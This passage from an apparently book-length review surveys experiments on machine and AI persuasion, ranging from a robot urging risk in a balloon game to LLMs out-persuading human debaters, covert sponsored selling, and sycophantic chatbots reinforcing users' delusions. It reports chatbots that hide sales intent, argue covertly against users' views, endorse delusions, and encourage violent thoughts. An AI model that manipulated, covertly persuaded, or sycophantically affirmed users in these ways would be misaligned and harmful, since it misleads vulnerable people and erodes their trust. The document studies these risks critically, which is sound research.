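In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) tested whether a machine's encouragement makes people take more risks. They had 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, play a game with 30 virtual balloons. Each press of a key inflated the balloon and added a penny to a temporary bank. Players could collect the money at any time, but if the balloon burst first, they lost what they had earned on it. Each balloon was set to burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps.

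The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 60. One group played alone. Another played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which read out the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also urged players on if they stopped before 50 pumps or if a balloon burst, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" One person's equipment failed, which left 59 in that group.

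The table compares the students whom the robot encouraged with the other two groups, using medians for pumps and bursts and averages for earnings.

| Comparison group | Pumps | Burst balloons | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played alone | 1.23 times as many | 1.38 times as many | 1.20 times as much |
| Played beside the silent robot | 1.22 times as many | 1.38 times as many | 1.16 times as much |

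The silent robot made almost no difference to risk-taking. Hanoch and colleagues contrast this with studies in which the mere presence of human peers increased risk-taking, and suggest that people did not feel judged by the robot. But the 2022 meta-analysis suggests that silent human peers may not make much difference either.

After a balloon burst, players who were alone typically pumped the next balloon 19% less than the one before the burst. Players with the encouraging robot did not cut back. Hanoch and colleagues think the encouragement overrode what players had learned from losing. That is possible, but players with the silent robot did not cut back significantly either.

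The robot's advice was also good. Someone who plans to stop at 30 pumps has a 98 in 128 chance of getting there and earns an average of about 23 pence per balloon. The best plan is to stop at 64, which earns an average of 32 pence. Players who stopped before 50 were therefore usually too cautious, and the robot pushed them towards a better strategy. The experiment shows that a machine can get people to take sensible risks with small sums of money, but not that it can get them to take foolish risks with their health.

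The size of the effect is less certain than the paper's statistics imply. Its test for pumps makes the result look too precise because it treats every pump as a separate event, although a cautious person tends to be cautious with all 30 balloons. The difference in earnings does not depend on that assumption and was still significant. No human gave the same encouragement, so the study cannot show whether a person would have had more influence.

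A later robot study, *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, adds little evidence. Its 56 participants inflated balloons differently in a game with a robot than without one, but they always played without it first, so practice could explain the change.

### Encouragement without an audience

A private chatbot conversation lacks most of what makes a dare hard to refuse, because no friends are watching and nobody will tell the story at school the next day. But users can still have an audience if they talk to the chatbot with friends or post a video of what it told them to do.

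Encouragement still seems to have some effect of its own. Hanoch's players had no friends watching, although they sat in a laboratory beside a robot and may have cared what the researchers thought. Education Week (2015) described a study in which teenagers changed their ratings of how risky various situations were in response to an imaginary peer, even though the researchers had made clear that nobody else would know their answers. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* tested 590 people and also found that other people's ratings shifted participants' own. The effect shrank between late childhood and late adolescence, perhaps because older participants had more experience of the situations and trusted their own judgement more.

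Those two studies measured opinions about risk, not risky acts, but they suggest how encouragement can work in private. The boy on the wall may jump for his friends while knowing that it is dangerous. If he is alone and asks a chatbot whether the water is deep enough, a confident yes could also lead him to jump by convincing him that it is safe. A chatbot is probably less effective than friends at getting people to do things they know are dangerous. It may be at least as effective when they can't judge the danger themselves, as with an unfamiliar drug or a change in the dose of a medicine.

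## Persuasion by conversational AI

In most of the experiments on obeying machines, the machine followed a fixed script, such as a few prods or a rule on a screen. In newer experiments, language models generate their own arguments and adapt them to what each person writes. Typically, people rate how much they agree with a statement, chat with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats with a model about something unrelated, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the persuasion.

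### Contests with human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, the conversations were about British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

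To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as 132 ordinary people from an online research site. They included 87 of the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament among 1,154 people, and hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinions compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

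| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some would have changed their answer without the conversation, so these percentages overstate its effect.

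Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. A tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

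The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in a short time rather than from a deeper understanding of people.

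This is the opposite of the result in the file-renaming experiments, where the human was in the room and could make it awkward to stop. Neither persuader could do that in a typed chat between strangers, and participants didn't know which persuader was human. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI may not be more persuasive than someone people already know and trust, such as a friend or a doctor.

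In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The Claude models were the most persuasive.

Most of the effect wears off. Five to ten months after the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This matters for decisions people make slowly, but it offers little protection to someone who acts on the night of the conversation.

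### Factual claims, true or false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight strategies at random. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than this simple instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

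The contest with debaters also linked persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the slowed-down AI also wrote shorter replies and kept people waiting, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the claims.

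Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, more claims may make it more likely that one matters to a given person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The third would be closer to manipulation than the other two because it works through a mental shortcut.

The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their conversation partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

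The experiments were about policy, but their results are also worrying for medical questions. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she can stop her heart medicine might receive a dozen reassuring statements within seconds and be unable to check any of them. The experiments don't show that she would stop taking it, but they give no reason to expect false reassurance to be less persuasive than true reassurance.

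### Arguments tailored to the person

Personalisation has had only a small measured effect on how persuasive chatbots are about politics. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about participants, such as their age, their party and the reasons for their view, raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

An experiment on investments found a much larger effect. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three drug-company shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases. Matching the AI's writing style to the person's personality made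 no reliable difference.

The shares were about equally attractive by design, so a small push could change someone's mind. Rahman and colleagues also suggest that personal details matter more when they are directly relevant to the decision. Someone's age and savings are good reasons to prefer one investment over another, but have little bearing on whether a policy is right. Decisions about medicines or a marriage are more like investment decisions in this respect.

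People who have confided in a chatbot for months have told it far more than any of these participants did. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to that situation by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In one condition, the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations. Changes in how close, competent and useful it seemed came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The study still covered only five days of conversation on assigned topics, whereas many of the documented cases lasted months.

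### From opinions to actions

Opinion scores do not show what people will do, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in the United Kingdom, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

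Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The 62 points that orders added in Milgram's laboratory are also a share of people, though signing is a far milder act. Part of the increase may have come from thinking about the cause, which the control group had not done. A leaflet might also have persuaded some people to sign. In the 2025 experiments on opinions, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

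The last of the four experiments that compared AI with human experts measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

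#### Different people and different methods

In two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found only a weak correlation between an AI's effect on people's opinions and its effect on whether they signed. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. If people signed because the conversation had changed their minds, the versions of the AI that changed the most minds should also have won the most signatures.

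With so few combinations, these correlations are imprecise, and the true figure in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Other results add to the evidence of a gap between changing opinions and changing behavior. In the first experiment, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15), and the second experiment showed the same pattern. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures.

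Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas signing rose mostly among those who had. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters, who may need a reason to act now rather than a new argument.

Two of the eight strategies aimed directly at action. In one, the AI helped people plan when, where and how they would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 percentage points. In the other, it led them from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, a sequence that resembles the small steps in Milgram's procedure. This raised signing by 20.6 points. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points, and one that gave facts about the issue raised it by 16.2. These differences are modest, so having the conversation at all mattered more than the technique.

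#### What this means for the chatbot cases

Many of the people in the documented cases already leaned towards the act. Bowen Wan wanted a lower dose of her epilepsy drug before ChatGPT gave her a schedule, and Zane Shamblin had announced his plan before ChatGPT replied with approval. The petition experiments suggest that a conversation can lead people to act on a view they already hold, because the effect on conduct was concentrated among such people. If so, a company has a weak defence in arguing that its chatbot did not change the person's mind.

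The comparison is limited because a supporter who hasn't signed a petition usually just hasn't got round to it, whereas someone who thinks about suicide usually also has strong reasons to live. Most people with such thoughts never act on them. The petition results show how prior agreement could make encouragement more dangerous, but not how large the effect would be. The same mechanism could also protect people. Someone who half wants to see a doctor already agrees with the idea, so a chatbot's help with planning the visit might be enough to get them to go.

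The AI in these experiments was also instructed to persuade, while the chatbots in the documented cases, as far as anyone knows, were not. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot without such instructions in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

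Participants rated ChatGPT as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet they pledged £25.80 on average after its advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because ChatGPT's advice could have changed the average pledge by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1, compared with no advice.

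ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the participants more than they adapted to it. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what it would do, it chose to give the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, nearly the same as the human advisers. An adviser that moves towards the user's own preference has little effect on the average donation, but it could still strengthen a dangerous preference the user already has.

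People's ratings of an adviser are a poor guide to its influence. In the experiment on shares, personalised arguments changed more rankings without making people think better of the AI. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave 360 people one of eight chatbots that talked about a charity, each with a different personality. The chatbot's overall personality changed how people felt about it but did not affect their donation decisions. People trusted the pessimistic versions less but tended to give more. A company that only asks users whether they trust a chatbot could therefore miss much of its influence.

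### Purchases, investments and health choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which either just listed sponsored books first or actively tried to sell them. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the scores for these answers, with zero for people who noticed no bias.

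| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to sell them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that hid its attempts to sell | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Active selling by the chatbot added about 34 percentage points to the effect of listing the books first. Labels and a warning reduced it by less than 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot was less effective when it hid its intentions, but it still influenced many people, and few of them noticed.

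The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so praise does not explain why only some conversations succeeded. Success was most closely linked to how the chatbot presented the other books, for example whether it added warnings about them or described them briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics, so something else about the conversations could explain the link. If the tactics did cause the success, a chatbot could steer people towards a harmful choice mainly by making the alternatives look worse. Some of the lawsuits similarly accuse ChatGPT of discouraging users from turning to their families or doctors.

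The choice mattered little to most participants. When they could swap their book for one dollar, between 61% and 70% took the money, with no significant difference between the groups. Steering someone between two unfamiliar novels is probably much easier than talking them out of a medicine they depend on. Most people who kept their book still kept it after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, although the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with active selling.

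#### Finance and health compared

The Google DeepMind study of manipulative tactics tested the same model on public policy, investments and health supplements. Using such tactics more often did not reliably make the model more successful, but the type of tactic seemed to matter. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief, unlike appeals to fear and guilt. Causation may partly run the other way, because the model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

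In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs and led more people to stake money than printed-style cards did.

In the health task, participants chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply, or ask to consult a health adviser. The version with manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. But neither version led significantly more people to pay for a trial or ask for a consultation.

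The weak result on health may mean that people are more careful about their health than about a small investment, but there are other explanations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stick more closely to its instructions when discussing health. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may be why they were harder for the chatbot to outperform. The result is therefore poor evidence that people resist chatbots' health advice.

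Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice cites research in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI gave poor reasons for it.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the topics themselves. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for ordinary tasks. With some of these voters, whenever it could fit the subject into the conversation, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic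 income, a regular government payment to everyone.

Eight weeks of this quiet campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the quiet campaign changed support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single conversation changed it by an estimated 21 points.

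The assistant with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never encountered a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a discussion of the topic.

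Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

The finding is reassuring about dangerous ideas that don't interest the user. If a chatbot rarely has an opening to mention such an idea, its harmful-push rate stays low, and each mention has little effect. The finding is less reassuring about the documented cases, because most of those users raised the subject themselves and returned to it for weeks or months. A chatbot did not have to draw Adam Raine or Stein-Erik Soelberg into talking about what troubled them. Their attention was closer to that of the participants in the single persuasive conversation, although those participants were paid.

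### Small stakes and healthy volunteers

The participants in these experiments risked very little. They could lose a pound or a few dollars, give their email address to a campaign, or end up with a book that suited them less. The largest sum was the £97 prize, which they would share only if they won it. Ethics rules forbid anything much worse. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, so they used minor losses instead. None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot can persuade someone to do something dangerous.

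Milgram avoided a similar problem by deceiving his participants. A researcher today could hardly let a depressed volunteer believe that a chatbot was recommending suicide, and even a false instruction to stop taking a medicine would be dangerous if someone followed it at home.

The effects could therefore be larger or smaller when the stakes are higher. People usually think more carefully when a mistake could injure them, which should make them harder to persuade. But someone who is desperate, psychotic or short of sleep may be easier to persuade than a volunteer earning £12 an hour. An AI that raises petition signing by 20 percentage points might not lead any more healthy people to harm themselves, but still be dangerous to a small number of people who are already close to doing so.

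## Agreement, attachment and reliance in long conversations

In many of the documented chatbot cases, the user brought the idea, the chatbot agreed, and the user came back with a stronger version. This differs from most of the persuasion experiments, where researchers chose the conclusion and the AI argued for it. Agreement weakens the doubts that might have stopped people from doing something they already had in mind, whereas an order or a dare pushes them towards something they are reluctant to do.

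### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a feedback loop. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are whispering about him. He tells a chatbot, which replies that his suspicion makes sense. The reply is fluent and confident and seems to come from a well-informed outsider, so he takes it as confirmation. Next he writes that his colleagues are planning to get him fired. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes his stronger claim and its own earlier agreement, so it is likely to agree again. If he starts to prefer the chatbot to his friends, fewer people will have the chance to tell him he is wrong. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes a similar four-phase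 path from ordinary use to psychosis.

The chatbot contributes to the loop largely because of how it is trained. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. People tend to like replies that support what they already believe, so the model learns to agree with them. Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure, because developers use ratings as a proxy for what is good for the user, and the two can differ.

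On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their account is speculative. They tested it in more than 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker worried about an incident at the office and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no real person took part.

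### From agreement to certainty

Agreement can mislead people even if they reason perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. After each of the first two guesses, GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers.

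Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The set 2-8-14 would prove the guess wrong, whereas 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, 8 sets fit the guess and 1,000 fit the true rule. If the chatbot picked at random from the sets that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely if the guess were right as if any even numbers would do, so a logical person would become much more confident in the guess. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the guess, the set is no evidence either way.

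The default version of GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a version told to confirm people's guesses. People became more confident, but few found the rule (5.9% with the default version and 8.4% with the confirming one). When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it. A version told to praise people did no worse than the default, at 11.8%, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. Nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether the default version was worse than no help, and people had no personal stake in a rule about numbers.

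*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In theory, a delusional spiral can start without mental illness or wishful thinking, though either could make it worse.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots influence each other in the chat logs of 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots. They had a language model label which of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion, and estimated how much earlier delusional messages from each side raised the odds that a later message would also be delusional. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced side sends before the effect of one message falls by half.

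| Influence | Average increase in odds | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 messages |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 times | 0.8 messages |
| User on their own later messages | 1.5 times | 2.4 messages |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 3.0 times | 2.5 messages |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which suggests that it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started. Sycophancy may therefore lead the chatbot to endorse a delusion at first, and its tendency to stay consistent may then keep the delusion going.

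A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs significantly better than one in which it only echoed them. This is evidence that the chatbot's replies affected what users wrote, but it does not prove that the chatbot caused their delusions. A sleepless night or a change of subject could have affected both sides of the conversation. With so many messages, even a weak link would be statistically significant. Human raters also agreed with only about two-thirds of the labels marking a user's message as delusional. As Mehta and colleagues point out, an experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would settle the question but be unethical.

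### Advice about conflicts with other people

Sycophancy also affects people who have no delusions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

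The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either supported what they had done or disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, those who received support felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval.

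People also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again, even though it made them less willing to apologise. A company that trains its models on user satisfaction could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap combines the effect of support with the effect of disapproval. Some of it may come from people who changed their minds when the chatbot said they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a fair midpoint is hard to find. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

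Another weakness of Cheng's comparison, according to Maier and colleagues, is that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people tend to argue. In their own experiment on charity donations, the human advisers were other participants in private chats. Even so, 87% of AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of human advisers. Outright challenges were rare from both AI (0%) and human advisers (3%). People rated advisers who seemed to agree with them as less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or AI.

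People trusted the AI more, but its advice did not significantly change how much they gave. This does not contradict Cheng's results, because Cheng compared support with disapproval and Maier's advisers almost never disapproved. Maier's experiment is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot does not necessarily change what people do, but weaker evidence that agreement is harmless. There was no wrong amount to give, and the amounts do not show whether people became more certain about their choice.

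### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Of those who discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

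The two groups received advice about different things, so the gap of 16 percentage points is not an added effect in the usual sense. Nobody knows how many participants would have done the same things without the chatbot. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers expected it. The study had no human advisers, so it does not show whether people would have followed a friend's advice just as often.

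The share of people who followed the advice did not vary measurably with the stakes, which the researchers defined by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but 62% still followed it for the most serious ones. They followed health advice more often than career advice (73% and 65%).

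These results are worrying if people don't become more careful as the stakes rise. But most of the problems were everyday ones, and a filter removed harmful replies before participants saw them, so people may have followed the high-stakes advice because it was good.

The filter also provides a rare estimate of how often chatbots give potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, about 1% of participants (22 of 2,302) would have received at least one. At the same rate, about 96,000 of 10 million such conversations would contain one. The rate could be very different in long conversations or among people in crisis, whom the study did not specifically recruit.

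People who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot had slightly lower well-being immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but two to three weeks later there was no difference. In both groups, about 6% to 8% of participants had clinically meaningful increases in anxiety or depression. People who followed advice about a personal problem improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so those who followed the advice may simply have been readier to make changes in their lives.

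A high rate of following advice would matter less if the advice were usually good. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with experience of giving advice, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. Without knowing the source, they ranked the AI's replies above the most popular human ones. GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Making a chatbot less sycophantic may therefore make people like its advice less, although the two models differ in other ways too.

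### Attachment and dependence

Attachment can strengthen the loop by drawing people back to the chatbot and away from others who might disagree. It is hard to say how many users are attached. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship and another in which 13% used it for emotional support. Among American adults, 16% had used it for companionship. The answers vary with the wording of the question, and people can use a chatbot for company without being dependent on it.

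Dohnány and colleagues cite studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The most isolated participants accounted for much of this pattern. The MIT study, a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may be especially drawn to chatbots because a chatbot will not reject them, and would then miss the human contact that might help them recover.

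Attachment and delusion can be closely connected, as in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed from 19 users who reported harm. Conversations tended to continue much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed love or friendship. These messages often appeared close to ones in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, which made up 21.2% of chatbot messages. More than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, but the study had no comparison group, so sycophancy might be nearly as common in ordinary conversations. Affection may have lengthened the conversations, or people who were already absorbed in them may have become affectionate.

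There is little direct evidence that attachment makes people easier to influence. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, people changed their beliefs about general-knowledge questions more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, and seeing it as conscious mattered less. People may therefore rely on a chatbot for facts because they respect its knowledge rather than because they feel close to it. Closeness could matter more for someone who asks whether life is worth living. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, so a single laboratory session may reveal little about attachment.

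### Safeguards in long conversations and newer models

A chatbot that replies safely at first may reply less safely later, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The logs are consistent with this. Chatbots' claims to be sentient, and declarations of love by chatbots and users, were much more common in longer conversations. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Dohnány and colleagues note that companies have often tested chatbots only in short conversations, so the tests miss behaviour that develops over days.

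*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, a language model played a suggestible user with conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas, or invented science. Human graders rated the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, such as reinforcing delusions or making the conversation more dramatic. Both models recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's recommendations peaked at the fourth turn. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely disagreed with the user.

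The test also showed that such scores can be unreliable. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when Kirgis and colleagues used it through the programmers' interface (API) as it did in ordinary ChatGPT. Tests of the API two months apart gave opposite results. Most published tests use the API, so their scores may not reflect what users experience. This applies to Spiral-Bench, the automated test on which Kirgis and colleagues based their own. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points on Spiral-Bench, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4.

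*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of a simulated user. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models wrote the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm. Every model showed some delusional and sycophantic behaviour, but less than the original chatbots had. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often when it received more of the earlier conversation.

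Some of the improvement over the original replies probably comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They deliberately selected harmful ones, so a fresh reply was likely to be better than the original. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, did much better when they tested it again. The test also left out features such as memory of earlier conversations, and each history contained at most 20 messages, whereas the users' full logs often ran to thousands.

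Newer models therefore seem less likely to endorse obvious delusions, but progress has been uneven. They still readily agree with ordinary plans. The AI adviser that affirmed 87% of people in Maier's experiment was GPT-5.5, released well after the models that Kirgis tested.

### Flatterers, shared delusions and online groups

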